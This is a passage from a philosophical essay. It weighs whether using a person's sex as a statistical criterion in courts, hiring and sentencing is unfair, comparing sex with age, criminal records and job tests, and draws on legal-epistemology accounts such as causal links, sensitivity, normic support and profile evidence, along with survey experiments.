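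American sentencing already uses the correlation. *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* describes prediction instruments, built from the records of past offenders, that judges use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The instruments give considerable weight to criminal history, which had always been a factor in sentencing, and explicitly add gender and age. They therefore combine two of the criteria compared above.

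### Accepting sex as evidence

The boldest reply to the rejoinder is to reject premise 3 and treat sex like any other evidence. The economist Bryan Caplan argues roughly this in Bet On It's *The Ethics and Etiquette of Statistical Discrimination*. He points out that everyone generalises from sex, whether they are choosing a female babysitter or marketing a men's magazine to men, and that people may even think it rude not to. If a practice were wrong whenever it harmed people who are above average for their group, no statistical discrimination would be permissible, which he thinks absurd. The main limit he recognises is etiquette, because we should not needlessly hurt people by telling them what we have inferred.

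Other uses of sex are even less controversial. Most sports have separate competitions for women. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration halved the recommended starting dose of the sleeping drug zolpidem for women, who on average clear it from the blood more slowly than men. Many women clear it faster than many men, so the dose is a statistical generalisation with errors in both directions.

These examples refute the view that sex is always an unfair criterion, but premise 3 says only that it sometimes is. They also differ from the cases of the court and the employer. The patient wants her dose to be right as much as the doctor does, and they can change it if it doesn't suit her. A women's race gives women a competition they have a chance of winning. The babysitter is a better example for Caplan, since a harmless man loses work because of what other men do. Either the parents treat him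 fairly, or they treat him unfairly and face no penalty. Choosing who comes into one's home is arguably more private than filling a post in a firm, but then the choice is acceptable because it is private, not because of the correlation alone.

The reply is hardest to accept in a murder trial. An Italian court convicted Amanda Knox, an American student, of killing her housemate, and Italy's highest court finally cleared her in 2015. Some people who followed the case argued that young women like her almost never commit such murders, so anyone who thought she was probably guilty had neglected the base rate. Should courts then give women a stronger presumption of innocence than men?

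Suppose men commit murder ten times as often as women, which is roughly true in many countries. A man and a woman shared a house with a murder victim. Before looking at the other evidence, an investigator puts the odds of guilt at 1 to 10 for the man and 1 to 100 for the woman. The investigator then finds evidence against each of them that is 200 times as likely if that person is guilty as if they are innocent. The odds rise to 20 to 1 for the man, a probability of 95%, and to 2 to 1 for the woman, or 67%. A court that convicts at 95% would convict the man and acquit the woman, even though the evidence against them is equally strong. It would need evidence ten times as strong to convict her.

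Sex still matters once we know that the suspect lived with the victim, although one answer is that it then hardly does. Sharing a house with the victim raises the probability of guilt for both suspects, but it does not make a woman as likely as a man to have done it. In the terms used for the phone records, it does not screen off sex.

A better answer is that ten to one is the wrong ratio to use for housemates. It comes from all murders, including gang shootings and fights outside bars, and the gap between the sexes is much narrower for some kinds of killing, such as parents killing their own children. The ratio for housemates could be well below ten to one, though it is unlikely to be exactly one to one.

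A juror who makes an allowance for sex may also be counting it twice, because the police and prosecutors may already have considered it when they decided whom to charge. If they charged women only on stronger evidence, the women who reach court could be guilty about as often as the men, even though far fewer women commit murder. So a court cannot infer from figures for the general population how often accused men and women are guilty.

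Both of these are arguments for getting the number right. If careful research showed that accused women were guilty half as often as accused men, even when the other evidence was equally strong, both arguments would support giving women the benefit of that difference. Someone who still wants the court to ignore sex needs a different kind of reason. One is that convicting men more readily would add to the statistics used to justify doing so. Another is that criminals would learn to use women for the jobs most likely to lead to arrest. These reasons concern the policy's consequences, and they might persuade even someone who saw nothing unfair in the individual verdict.

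### What people accept in surveys

Survey evidence suggests that people deny Premise 3 fairly often, at least outside criminal verdicts, although people who use it in arguments often treat it as undeniable.

Scurich and Monahan (2016), in *Evidence-based sentencing*, asked more than 600 people, weighted to represent the American population, whether they would support shorter sentences for older than for younger offenders, for women than for men, and for white than for black offenders, all else being equal. Although the question presented all three traits as predictors of reoffending, more than three-quarters of respondents were open to using age and almost half to using gender, while more than three-quarters opposed using race. Respondents evidently cared which trait was used, not only whether it predicted reoffending.

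An experiment with real money found even more acceptance. Gagnon and Nosenzo (2026), in *Discrimination Preferences*, asked 3,537 British adults to allocate bonuses to workers who had already completed a task. A typical decision involved six men, six women and six bonuses. Participants could see how much work each group had done but not how much each individual had done, and the amounts men and women did overlapped. They could choose how many bonuses went to men and how many to women, or have six recipients drawn at random from all twelve workers. Choosing to give either group more than three bonuses counted as discrimination.

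When men and women had done equal amounts of work on average, nearly everyone treated them equally. When one sex had done more on average, 58% of participants favoured that sex, although they gained nothing by doing so, and 37% refused to discriminate. The share who discriminated rose to 71% when favouring the more productive group also paid the participant more. Participants were less willing to discriminate by LGBTQ+ status: 39% favoured the more productive group and 50% refused. Gagnon and Nosenzo call this a paradox of meritocracy, because the same concern for merit that makes people reject discrimination between equally productive groups makes them discriminate when one group is more productive.

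The set-up favoured the correlation defence, because participants could not find out what any individual had done, and a worker who missed out lost a bonus rather than a job. Nørregaard (2025), in *Accurate, Efficient, and Immoral?*, used a harsher case, in which a public-sector manager rejects every applicant from an ethnic minority. She varied whether the manager disliked the group or only wanted an efficient workplace, and whether its members really were more likely than other people to accept bribes. Most people in both her samples, 2,055 Danes and 1,939 Americans, objected to the manager's decision.

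Accuracy mattered, though. About a third more Danes accepted or tolerated the rejection when it rested on accurate statistics than when it came from dislike alone. Telling the Americans that the group difference was real more than doubled their acceptance of a manager who wanted efficiency, and raised acceptance even more for one who acted from dislike. Inaccurate statistics made the manager no more acceptable than dislike did. Nørregaard (2026), in *When Do People View Discrimination as Morally Acceptable?*, warns that people can misuse accurate statistics to make discrimination seem acceptable. Both experiments concerned ethnicity, and Scurich and Monahan's respondents were much more tolerant of the use of gender than of race, so Nørregaard's figures may understate how many people would accept the same treatment by sex. Kuhn and Osaki (2023), in *When is Discrimination Unfair*, likewise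 found that judgements of race-based hiring depended on how good the employer's information was.

People's judgments also depend on which sex is disadvantaged. Men lose if a court treats being male as evidence of violence, while an employer who treats being female as a sign of future leave disadvantages women. In *People Judge Discrimination Against Women More Harshly Than Discrimination Against Men*, Feess, Feld and Noy (2021) gave people workplace scenarios that were identical except that the sexes were reversed. Both a representative American sample and a larger online one judged the treatment morally worse when the victim was a woman. Scurich and Monahan's respondents might therefore have been less open to using gender if it had lengthened women's sentences. A critic who uses the example of the male defendant is probably relying on a weaker reaction than one who uses the female applicant.

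*What is the folk concept of discrimination?* (Lippert-Rasmussen, Serritzlew and colleagues, 2024) found that respondents were readier to call something ethnic discrimination when the person responsible came from a different ethnic group, but that for gender this made no difference. So if an employer rejects the applicant because women take more leave, people would be as ready to call it discrimination when the employer is a woman as when he is a man. Surprisingly, respondents were also more inclined to see discrimination when nobody else had been treated better. But the study was about what people call discrimination, not about when they think it is wrong.

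None of this shows that deciding by sex is fair, and a vote couldn't show that either. But a critic should choose the example carefully. One clear case is enough for Premise 3, and someone who would happily give a bonus to the more productive sex may still be appalled by a court that convicts a man for being male.

### Stronger numbers and better evidence

Some defenders accept premise 3 but explain the unfairness without giving up F. They may say that sex is too weak a predictor. To test this, suppose sex were a much stronger predictor, with 760 of the 800 accused men guilty but only 10 of the 200 accused women. A court that convicted all the men and acquitted all the women would be right in 950 of 1,000 cases. Phi would be 0.86, far above the validity of any hiring method.

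There would now be 40 innocent men in prison instead of 320, a great improvement, but each of the 40 could still complain that the court knew nothing about him except that he was a man. This objection may not be specific to sex, since people might be just as unhappy with a conviction based on any other group statistic, so hiring is again a clearer test. Suppose 95% of men and 5% of women can lift the loads that a removal firm handles, and the firm hires only men. If a woman can lift them, the firm has rejected her for her sex when a short lifting test would have shown that she could do the job, and the small number of women in her position does not weaken her complaint.

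The objection disappears when the correlation is perfect. Nobody thinks a sperm bank treats women unfairly by accepting only male donors, because no woman could provide what it needs. A stronger correlation matters mainly because it leaves fewer people with a complaint. Unless the correlation is perfect, some people still have one, and a defender who blames the unfairness on a weak correlation has no answer for them. That reply would also do little to defend F, which predicts guilt exactly as well as being male does in the original table.

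A different explanation is that better evidence makes sex redundant. If sex adds no information about guilt once the phone records are known, the court loses nothing by ignoring it, and a man convicted because of his sex has suffered for no purpose. We can again test this by supposing that sex does add information. Suppose 500 of the accused men and 80 of the women were at the scene, and 460 of those men (92%) and 56 of those women (70%) are guilty. If a court used sex and convicted only when the probability of guilt was at least 90%, it would convict all 500 men and acquit all 80 women, although their phone records were identical.

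If the court ignored sex, it would have to treat the 580 people at the scene alike. Of these, 516 (89%) are guilty, which is just below the court's standard for conviction. It could acquit everyone, including 460 guilty men it would otherwise have convicted, or lower the standard slightly and convict everyone, including 24 innocent women it would otherwise have acquitted. Somebody who thinks it unfair to convict by sex must now be willing to accept one of these outcomes.

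Some people would be unwilling to exclude sex. Hinsch, for example, sees no need to do so when it is only one predictor among many. But refusing useful information on grounds of fairness is not unusual, and courts have sometimes rejected rules based on sex even where the statistics behind them were sound. Even Caplan allows an exception for grading. He says a professor who combined exam results with outside information about students would predict their abilities more accurately, but universities promise "judging people as individuals" and it would be wrong to break the promise. This explanation depends on the promise, but many students would presumably object to a mark adjusted for their sex even without one.

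### Naming the difference

The defender can still reply that F differs from sex in some way that matters. This is the most promising reply, but in making it the defender concedes the rejoinder's conclusion, because the defender is relying on something besides correlation. The defender also has to name the difference and check it against other criteria.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses several accounts of which traits can ground discrimination. They are meant as definitions, but they also provide possible reasons why sex might be special. One is that people cannot choose their sex. Another is that sex is socially salient, meaning that, unlike eye colour, it influences how people treat one another across many areas of life. A third is that sex marks out a disadvantaged group. The table applies these accounts to the four test cases, with the two sexes listed separately.

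| Criterion | Outside the person's control? | Socially salient? | Marks a disadvantaged group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being female | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Being male | Yes | Yes | Generally not |
| Being over sixty-five | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| Prior conviction | Usually not | Yes | Arguable |
| Failing a job test | Partly | Little | Not as such |

Lack of control distinguishes sex from a prior conviction. It works less well for age, because nobody chooses their age, yet most people accept an age limit for airline pilots. The entry adds that people can change their religion or marital status, but rejecting someone for either can still be discrimination. Job tests are also difficult to classify, because applicants can practise for them but may have had little control over the talent or schooling that decides the result.

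Social salience applies to both sexes, so it can explain why the male defendant and the female job applicant both have a complaint. But it also applies to age and criminal records, which people accept as criteria in some decisions but not others. At most, social salience could be a reason to suspect that a criterion is unfair, and something else would have to confirm the suspicion.

Group disadvantage explains why using sex is unfair in the hiring case, but it has trouble with the criminal case. If using sex is unfair only when it burdens a disadvantaged group, the 320 men whom the court convicted for being male can complain that they were innocent, but not that the court judged them by their sex. Some people will accept this conclusion. Degn, in *Can minorities discriminate against majorities?*, contrasts this sort of view with a symmetric conception, on which discrimination can run in any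 direction. A critic who takes the one-directional view should not use male defendants to illustrate the rejoinder.

A failed test and an applicant's sex are both facts about that applicant, and if Hinsch is right, interpreting a test result also means generalising from other people. This counts against the distinction many people would probably draw, that the test result is about this applicant while the statistic is about women in general.

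## Must the criterion be evidence about the particular person?

Many philosophers and lawyers nevertheless distinguish bare statistics from individualised evidence, which bears on one person's case, not just on people of their kind. If a fair criterion must be individualised, sex is unfair because it supports only a bare statistic. A defender of F could then accept the sex rejoinder, provided F is individualised.

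The case for requiring evidence about the particular person relies mainly on two imaginary trials, both quoted by Krauss in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*. In the first, by the philosopher L. J. Cohen, the organisers of a rodeo count 1,000 people in the seats but know that only 499 paid. They issued no tickets, and nobody can say whether a particular spectator, A, paid or climbed the fence. The probability that A did not pay is 0.501. A civil court needs only to find a claim more likely true than false, so it seems that the organisers should win the price of admission from A. By the same reasoning, they should win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

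In the legal scholar Charles Nesson's case, 25 identically dressed prisoners are in a yard with a guard. A distant witness sees one prisoner hide in a shed while the other 24 kill the guard. The man in the shed then rejoins the group, so each prisoner is 96% likely to be guilty. A court that convicted all 25 would punish 24 murderers and one innocent man, which is acceptable even if a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Yet most people who write about the case think the court should not convict any of them on this evidence. Psychologists have found the same reluctance in experiments and call it the Wells effect, as the philosopher Ross reports.

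Courts can be reluctant to rely on statistics even when they are as reliable as other evidence that courts accept. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), Enoch, Spectre and Fisher compare two versions of a bus accident. In one, a witness who is right about 70% of the time says that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, nobody saw the bus, but Blue Bus runs 70% of the buses in the area. Courts accept the testimony and usually reject the market share, although relying on either would lead to mistakes equally often. If courts are right to treat the two differently, the testimony must have some advantage other than a higher probability that the bus belonged to Blue Bus.

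### A causal link to the fact

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that the missing element is a causal connection. In her main example, a taxi forces a driver off the road at night. Red Cab owns six in ten of the taxis in town, and Green Cab owns the rest. If a witness says the taxi looked red, that is individualised evidence against Red Cab, because the taxi's being red would explain why it looked red to him.

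Evidence can also concern a cause of the accident instead of an effect. If Red Cab had held a drunken party for its drivers that evening, the party would help explain why a red taxi was weaving across the road. Or the evidence and the accident may have a common cause. Suppose a red taxi hit a parked car four blocks further on, and its driver was obviously drunk. His drunkenness would explain both crashes. Red Cab's share of the town's taxis has none of these connections to the accident.

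This is a partial answer to Hinsch's point that we interpret all evidence by generalising from other cases. Thomson accepts that our confidence in a causal link may rest on statistics, such as how often things that are not red look red to the witness. She even counts some statistics as individualised, because what matters to her is the causal connection. For example, if the racial make-up of an employer's workforce is very different from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both the difference and the rejection of a particular Black applicant.

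Thomson thinks the causal connection matters because, without it, a jury that reached a true verdict would just have been lucky. Suppose two men independently shoot at a third, one firing 95 pellets and the other five, and a single pellet kills him. If a jury convicted the man who fired 95 of murder on those figures alone, and he was the killer, it would be like someone who correctly believes that a lottery ticket will lose because most tickets do. This is so even though the figures might seem sufficient to convict him, since more than two-thirds of the judges in one survey put "beyond reasonable doubt" at a probability of 95% or less. An appropriate causal link would guarantee that he was the killer, and Thomson sympathises with the view that a jury needs to think it has such a guarantee before it imposes a penalty.

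The philosopher Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, objects that a court may properly rely on a witness who turns out to be lying. If the witness says the taxi was red when it was green, the taxi's being red did not cause his testimony, but a court with no reason to doubt him did nothing wrong in believing him. Thomson can reply that her requirement concerns what the jury has reason to believe. In a civil case, the jury must think it more likely than not that the facts before it guarantee the defendant's liability, and that belief can be reasonable even if it is mistaken.

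That reply makes the requirement workable, but leaves it unclear why the defendant should care. A company that pays for an accident it did not cause loses the same amount whether the court relied on its market share or on a dishonest witness. Thomson herself says it is "a very hard question to answer" why a causal link should make us more willing to impose liability.

### Sensitivity and incentives

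Enoch and his co-authors ask instead what would have happened if the defendant had been innocent. They call a belief sensitive if the person holding it would most probably not have held it if it had been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus, and the court would not have held Blue Bus liable. But Blue Bus would still have run 70% of the buses, so a court that relied on market share would still have held it liable.

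Smith gives counterexamples to show that sensitivity is neither necessary nor sufficient. Suppose the witness had a grudge against Blue Bus and would have blamed it whatever she saw. Her testimony is insensitive even if it is true, but a court that knows nothing of the grudge may still rely on it. Now suppose 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and the till shows that only one of them paid. The police stop Joe, who is carrying one. He had not planned to get a television and took it only because he saw others looting. If he had not stolen it, he would have gone home without one, and there would have been no case against him. The evidence is therefore sensitive, but convicting Joe because 99 of the 100 televisions were stolen seems no better than convicting one of the prisoners in the yard.

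Cohen's rodeo also causes trouble, because the figures are so close. If A is a gatecrasher, a finding against him is sensitive. If he had paid and everyone else had behaved as they did, 500 people would have paid, the probability that A had not paid would have been exactly one half, and the organisers would have lost. Yet this sensitivity does little to make the finding fairer.

The authors answer worries about bad witnesses by saying that any evidence can be insensitive when it is misleading, but statistical evidence is insensitive even when it is good. Joe's case is difficult for that reply. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, have since defended the account against counterexamples. But their argument against bare statistics does not depend on courts valuing sensitivity for its own sake, and they doubt that courts should. In the 2012 paper's example, you are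 choosing a legal system for your children. System A convicts people only on sensitive evidence, while System B is less strict about evidence but convicts fewer innocent people. The paper calls choosing A "epistemological fetishism".

On this view, courts should focus on incentives. Suppose John is outside a stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket, and 98% of the people inside got in without one. If courts convict spectators on that figure, they will convict John whether or not he pays, so the law gives him no reason to pay. If they insist on evidence such as a video of him climbing the fence, the law gives him a reason to pay. The argument is adapted from one by the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico about evidence of bad character. Like the 98% figure, such evidence is fixed before the person decides whether to break the law.

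Di Bello and O'Neil object, first, that a statistic removes the incentive to obey the law only when it is enough, or nearly enough, to convict someone by itself. A man with a burglary record usually keeps that incentive, because a court would need other evidence to convict him and would be much more likely to have it if he committed the crime. Their second objection is that the state owes deterrence to the public. A defendant has no special claim to it, so its loss does not explain how the court wrongs him. Enoch and colleagues could answer that they set out to justify the law's suspicion of statistics, not to identify a grievance. But the critic who uses the sex rejoinder says that a man convicted for being male has a grievance, and the incentive argument does not identify one.

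### Errors that call for an explanation

Smith proposes that a court should convict only if the evidence gives what he calls normic support to the defendant's guilt. Evidence does this when, given that evidence, the defendant's innocence would require more explanation than their guilt. If a witness says she saw a Blue Bus and it was really another company's, something must explain her false testimony. Perhaps she lied, or the bus had a misleading logo. But if Blue Bus runs 90% of the buses and the one in the accident belonged to another company, no such explanation is needed, because the bus was simply one of the other 10%.

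Unlike sensitivity, normic support does not depend on facts the court cannot see, such as whether Joe stole the television or what he would otherwise have done. The court can recognise that his innocence would need no special explanation, because one person did pay and it could have been him.

Normic support does not ensure accuracy, and Smith offers it only as a necessary condition for a verdict. A witness may be mistaken in so many ways, in bad light or after a long delay, that her testimony is not very likely to be true, even though any particular mistake would have an explanation. A court therefore also needs a sufficiently high probability that the claim is true.

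DNA evidence is the hardest case for Smith. Suppose a crime-scene sample matches one person in a police database, and nothing else connects that person with the crime. An expert says that a coincidental match is extremely unlikely. But a coincidental match would need no further explanation, so Smith's standard would not allow a conviction, however small the chance of error. Some American courts have convicted on little more than such a match. Smith does not say they were wrong, and he accepts that someone might take these cases as a reason to reject his standard. Sensitivity gives the opposite answer, because there would have been no match if the person who left the DNA had stayed away.

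Enoch and colleagues also ask why a court should particularly want to avoid errors that need no explanation, since they do as much harm as other errors. Smith admits that he has no full answer, but he mentions the idea that a court should find someone guilty only on evidence that would justify believing they were guilty. On this view, if bare statistics never justify that belief, they cannot justify the verdict.

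### Knowing that someone is guilty

The philosopher Sarah Moss requires more than justified belief, arguing that defendants have a right not to be convicted unless the jury knows they are guilty. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Moss thinks knowing something involves being able to rule out the relevant possibilities in which it is false. In the prison yard case, one such possibility is that this defendant was the man in the shed, and the 24 in 25 figure does not rule it out. On this account, a juror who knows only that most people like the defendant are guilty does not know that he is guilty once she takes seriously the possibility that he is an exception.

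She must take it seriously, Moss argues, because of a moral norm, the rule of consideration, which tells us to keep such possibilities in mind when we form beliefs about people. Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, argues that Moss's account of legal proof crucially depends on this rule and should be rejected. Krauss objects more generally that even if statistics cannot give a jury knowledge, there is no good reason to think that a conviction requires it. Trials exist mainly to find out what happened, and a court that ignores accurate evidence makes more mistakes, which victims and the public have to bear.

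One reply is that a conviction condemns someone for having done something, and it may be wrong to condemn someone you merely think is probably guilty. Enoch and colleagues accept that this could make knowledge indirectly relevant to law, but say that nobody has yet worked out which attitudes require knowledge and why verdicts should depend on them.

Moss's requirement is also very strict. Nobody can know something false, so a jury that convicts an innocent person fails to meet it, however careful the jurors were. Günther (2025), in *Probability of Guilt*, proposes a weaker rule, that a court should convict if and only if it is rational for it to believe that the defendant is guilty. A careful jury could then make an honest mistake without breaking the rule.

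None of these accounts fits everything that courts do. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025) points out that courts regularly treat statistical evidence as sufficient in lawsuits over exposure to harmful substances. Krauss adds that courts may also accept it when no one can tell exactly who caused a harm. In these cases, insisting on individualised evidence could leave every victim without a remedy.

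### What predicts a crime and what a crime leaves behind

In 1992, police in Minneapolis arrested two Hmong brothers after someone delivered a package of raw opium to their apartment. At the trial, an expert told the jury that 95% of opium smuggling cases in the area involved Hmong people, who made up 6% of the population. If those cases reflect who smuggles opium, a Hmong person was about 297 times as likely to smuggle it as anyone else. The jury convicted the brothers, but an appeals court reversed the convictions because the prosecution had invited jurors to count ancestry as evidence of guilt.

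Di Bello and O'Neil call evidence like this profile evidence. It shows that people with a certain feature are more likely to commit a type of crime, and it would exist whether or not the defendant committed this one. A fingerprint is different because the crime itself may have produced it. They argue that this difference matters because of its effect on innocent people. A lawmaker deciding whether to allow profile evidence can tell in advance which defendants it could count against. If courts allow it and juries weigh it correctly, an innocent person who fits the profile will run a higher risk of conviction than one who does not.

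They hold that this violates innocent defendants' right to equal protection, meaning a right not to face a higher risk of conviction than others on comparably serious charges. To show that this right exists, they imagine a state that gives defendants with a college degree twelve jurors and those without one only six, because guilty people without degrees reoffend more and wrongly acquitting them therefore does more harm. The state may care equally about every innocent defendant, and six jurors may be reasonable protection, but an innocent person without a degree could still complain that others are better protected.

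Di Bello and O'Neil think fingerprints and eyewitnesses do not have this problem, because either could mistakenly incriminate anyone. The same is true of motive, since nobody can say before a crime which innocent people will have quarrelled with the victim. Some people do run a higher risk of being misidentified. In one review of the research, an innocent Black suspect was 56% more likely to be misidentified by a white witness than by a Black one. But the jury should then give the white witness's testimony less weight, and Di Bello and O'Neil think this prevents the higher risk of misidentification from becoming a higher risk of conviction. A profile cannot be corrected this way, because giving it the correct weight makes the risks unequal.

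The correction may work less well than they suggest. Suppose witnesses misidentify ten in a hundred innocent defendants from a busy neighbourhood and five in a hundred from a quiet one. To equalise the risks, juries would have to convict the misidentified people from the busy neighbourhood exactly half as often as those from the quiet one. Giving the testimony less weight should reduce convictions, but we have no reason to expect it to halve them. Profiles and other evidence could then differ partly in degree.

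Their argument does not apply to the rodeo, since anyone might find themselves in a crowd where most people got in without paying. They do not regard this as a failure, because most writers think the rodeo figures are insufficient for a verdict but do not think a court should refuse to hear them. Picinali (2015), in *Base-rates of negative traits*, thinks it matters little in practice whether group statistics are sufficient for a verdict, because prosecutors are very unlikely to bring anyone to trial on those alone. He asks instead whether they may count as evidence at all. In his example, a father accused of seriously injuring his daughter belongs to a disadvantaged minority in which violent punishment of children is more common. Picinali concludes that if the figures are accurate, there is no decisive moral reason to ignore them.

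Di Bello and O'Neil give a reason that does not depend on the figures being wrong or the jury prejudiced, but they allow that other considerations can outweigh it, especially when a profile helps the defence. Telling a jury that college graduates commit less crime is unfair to innocent defendants who did not go to college, but forbidding it would increase the graduates' risk of mistaken conviction without reducing anyone else's. By the same reasoning, a court might let Amanda Knox point out that women rarely commit murder but forbid a prosecutor to point out that men commit it more often. Male defendants would have a complaint, but perhaps not one strong enough to stop her.

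### Sex, age, convictions and test scores

The table applies four of these tests to the criteria. It omits Moss's requirement because that requirement concerns legal proof, but sex, age and a criminal record would all fail it if a court relied on them alone.

| Criterion and what it is meant to show | Causal link to the fact? | Sensitive to the fact? | Would an error need explaining? | Could it count against anyone? |
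|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being male, as evidence of an assault | Disputed | No | No | No |
| Being over sixty-five, as evidence of unfitness to fly | Yes | No | No | Eventually |
| A burglary record, as evidence of a new burglary | Perhaps | No | No | No |
| A job test score, as evidence of ability | Yes | If the test is good | If the test is good | Yes |

Sex clearly fails three of the four tests. A man accused of assault would still be male if he were innocent, and his innocence would need no explanation, since most men have not assaulted anyone. The result is less certain under Thomson's account. She accepts the drunken party as individualised evidence because it would help to cause the accident. If being male contributes to violence, whether through biology or upbringing, it looks like the same sort of evidence. She could not exclude sex just because being male does not guarantee an assault,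 since the party did not guarantee an accident either. She would have to say how direct or how strong a cause must be.

Prior convictions are mostly like sex in this respect. Di Bello and O'Neil cite a figure that a convicted burglar is 125 times as likely as a member of the general population to commit burglary, but he would have the same record if he were innocent of the new charge. This helps to explain why people are less willing to use a record at trial than at a bail hearing. It also means that someone who defends the use of prior convictions cannot answer the rejoinder about sex by saying that a record is individualised evidence of the new crime.

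There are two ways to distinguish a criminal record from a person's sex. Thomson might say that a lasting disposition to steal explains both the old burglary and the new one, as the driver's drunkenness explained both crashes. Enoch and colleagues observe that using a record weakens the deterrent for people who already have one but gives everyone else a reason to avoid getting one. Using a person's sex has no such benefit. Di Bello and O'Neil are not persuaded that a past choice should reduce someone's protection at trial, at least once they have served their sentence, though they are less sure about choices such as joining a criminal gang.

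As a criterion, age is much like sex, although people object to it less. The argument about equal risk suggests one reason. A lawmaker knows which pilots are over sixty-five at any given time, but every pilot who lives long enough will pass that age, whereas men do not expect to spend part of their lives as women.

Even a job test, which seems the clearest case of evidence about the particular person because ability helps to cause the score, can fail strict sensitivity. Strict sensitivity requires that an able applicant who passed would most probably have failed without the ability. With a test as weak as F, 70% of the applicants who cannot do the job pass anyway, so she would probably have passed too. It would also take little explaining if someone who passed turned out to be a poor worker. Many real selection tests have the same problem, so strict versions of these accounts imply that ordinary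 hiring methods, like sex, do not provide evidence about the particular person.

If we require only that the score depend to some extent on ability, the test passes, but so does nearly worthless evidence. Suppose a burglar gets mud on his shoes by crossing the victim's garden, and half the innocent people in town also have muddy shoes because it has rained. If he had stayed at home, his shoes would be clean, so the mud is sensitive to his guilt even in the strict sense. It is also causally linked to the crime. But if every burglar that day had muddy shoes, the mud would only double the odds of guilt, and a court would be foolish to convict everyone with muddy shoes.

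So a fair criterion has to be reasonably accurate as well as individualised. A defender who accepts both conditions can explain why the removal firm should use a lifting test rather than hire only men, because an applicant who cannot lift the loads will nearly always fail the test. The defender will have more difficulty with an ability test that picks the better of two applicants 60% of the time.

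### When the fact is in the future

When an employer or a bail judge makes a prediction, the predicted event hasn't happened yet, so it can't have left any traces. A defendant's next offence did not cause anything in his file. His age, record and sex would be the same whether or not he was going to reoffend. Sensitivity tests whether the evidence depends on the fact, so it is of very little use for these predictions.

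Thomson's account does better because it allows evidence about causes. In one of her examples, a lottery ticket seller tears up the stub of a woman's ticket before the winning stub is drawn. Someone who saw this could know that she would lose, but someone who had only worked out the odds could not. Predictions about people rarely have such a guarantee. The closest case might be a defendant who has bought a gun and told his friends whom he intends to shoot. Most predictors are only contributing causes, and if a court may use those, it may have to accept youth and being male too.

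Asking which errors need explaining does not help either. If seven in ten people with a certain score reoffend, no special explanation is needed when one of them does not. If predictions had to meet that standard, a judge could hardly ever detain anyone before trial, and an employer could hardly ever predict who would do well. Smith discusses a similar worry about everyday beliefs. Someone who believes she cannot afford a safari next year is assuming that she will not win the lottery, and the odds alone do not give that assumption normic support. He thinks his view can deal with such cases, and that the problem does not arise in the same form for legal verdicts.

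One could instead limit the demand for individualised evidence to past facts. Enoch and colleagues remark that people are not initially suspicious of statistics in some decisions about allocating resources or preventing harm. But the employer who rejected a woman because women take more leave was also making a prediction. If predictions are exempt, this account does not cover one of the central cases behind the sex rejoinder.

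The argument from unequal risk does apply to predictions about future conduct, but it forbids too much. Among defendants who would not reoffend if released, those with a feature that predicts reoffending run a higher risk of detention. This is as true of age, unemployment and previous convictions as it is of sex. Di Bello and O'Neil confine their argument to the stage of a trial that decides guilt, and leave open whether a similar objection applies when police choose whom to stop and search.

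The incentive argument is least affected by the change, because it concerns what people can still do. An insurer gives drivers a reason to be careful if it charges more to those who have caused accidents, but not if it charges young men more because of their age and sex. This difference distinguishes sex from a driving record without requiring either to be evidence of a particular future crash. But it is a reason to prefer one pricing system to another, and a careful young man who pays the higher premium may think his complaint is about more than the insurer's failure to encourage him.

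## Choice, individuality and respect

The careful young driver may object that he can choose how he drives, but the insurer charges him more for his age and sex, which he cannot choose. On this view, a fair criterion is one that a person could have avoided meeting, so sex is an unfair criterion.

In 1979 the legal scholar Barbara Underwood explained why predictions make this worry pressing. A parole board that predicts a prisoner's conduct treats it as the result of facts about him, which fits badly with regarding him as a person who chooses what to do. The problem is smaller if he controls those facts, because he can then affect the board's decision. But Underwood pointed out that using facts people control can also make them less free. If a board favours married prisoners because they reoffend less, a prisoner can improve his chances by marrying, but the board has put pressure on a choice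 that ought to be his.

Control also depends on timing. A burglar could have avoided his conviction, but he cannot undo it twenty years later. If control is to distinguish a criminal record from a person's sex, the test must be whether the person once had a fair chance to avoid the feature, not whether they can change it today.

### Unchosen features that people accept

The age limit for pilots already poses a problem for the control test. Mogensen's *Racial Profiling and Cumulative Injustice* adds two other practices that many people accept, higher car insurance premiums for young men and a minimum voting age. The voting age is the clearer example, because a thoughtful fifteen-year-old has no way to show that she is fit to vote.

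Talent and disability raise a similar problem for the control test. An orchestra may turn away a violinist who has practised for years but has a poor ear, and an airline may turn away a blind applicant for a pilot's job. Neither applicant could have avoided the feature that rules them out. But that feature is more or less the inability to do the job, and the employer is not using it to predict something else. So a defender of the control test could apply it only to proxies. The test would then permit the airline's decision but not allow a warehouse to reject a deaf applicant because deaf workers have more accidents on average. Many people would draw the line in about the same place.

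Asking whether people who lack the target can avoid the criterion would improve the test further. An innocent man cannot avoid being male, but he can usually avoid a criminal record by not committing crimes. Similarly, an able applicant can usually pass a job test by turning up and trying. With a test as weak as F, 60 of the 540 able applicants still fail, and some of them may have slept badly. Letting those applicants retake the test would help them, but it would not help a woman whom the employer rejected for being female.

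If the age limit for pilots is fair, even the improved test gives the wrong answer about it, because a pilot who still sees perfectly well at sixty-six cannot avoid being sixty-six. The test also fails to explain why people accept prior convictions more readily at a bail hearing than at a trial, since the burglar had the same chance to avoid his record in both cases.

Religion poses the opposite problem, since people can change it and the law still protects it. An employer who hires only churchgoers can't justify rejecting an atheist by saying that anyone can go to church. In *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom*, Moreau explains this in terms of autonomy. Deliberative freedom means being able to decide things like where to work and how to present oneself without always having to treat some trait of one's own as a disadvantage. An atheist who must weigh her prospects at work against her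 beliefs lacks this freedom. So does a woman who has to consider what the firm assumes about women before she applies for a promotion.

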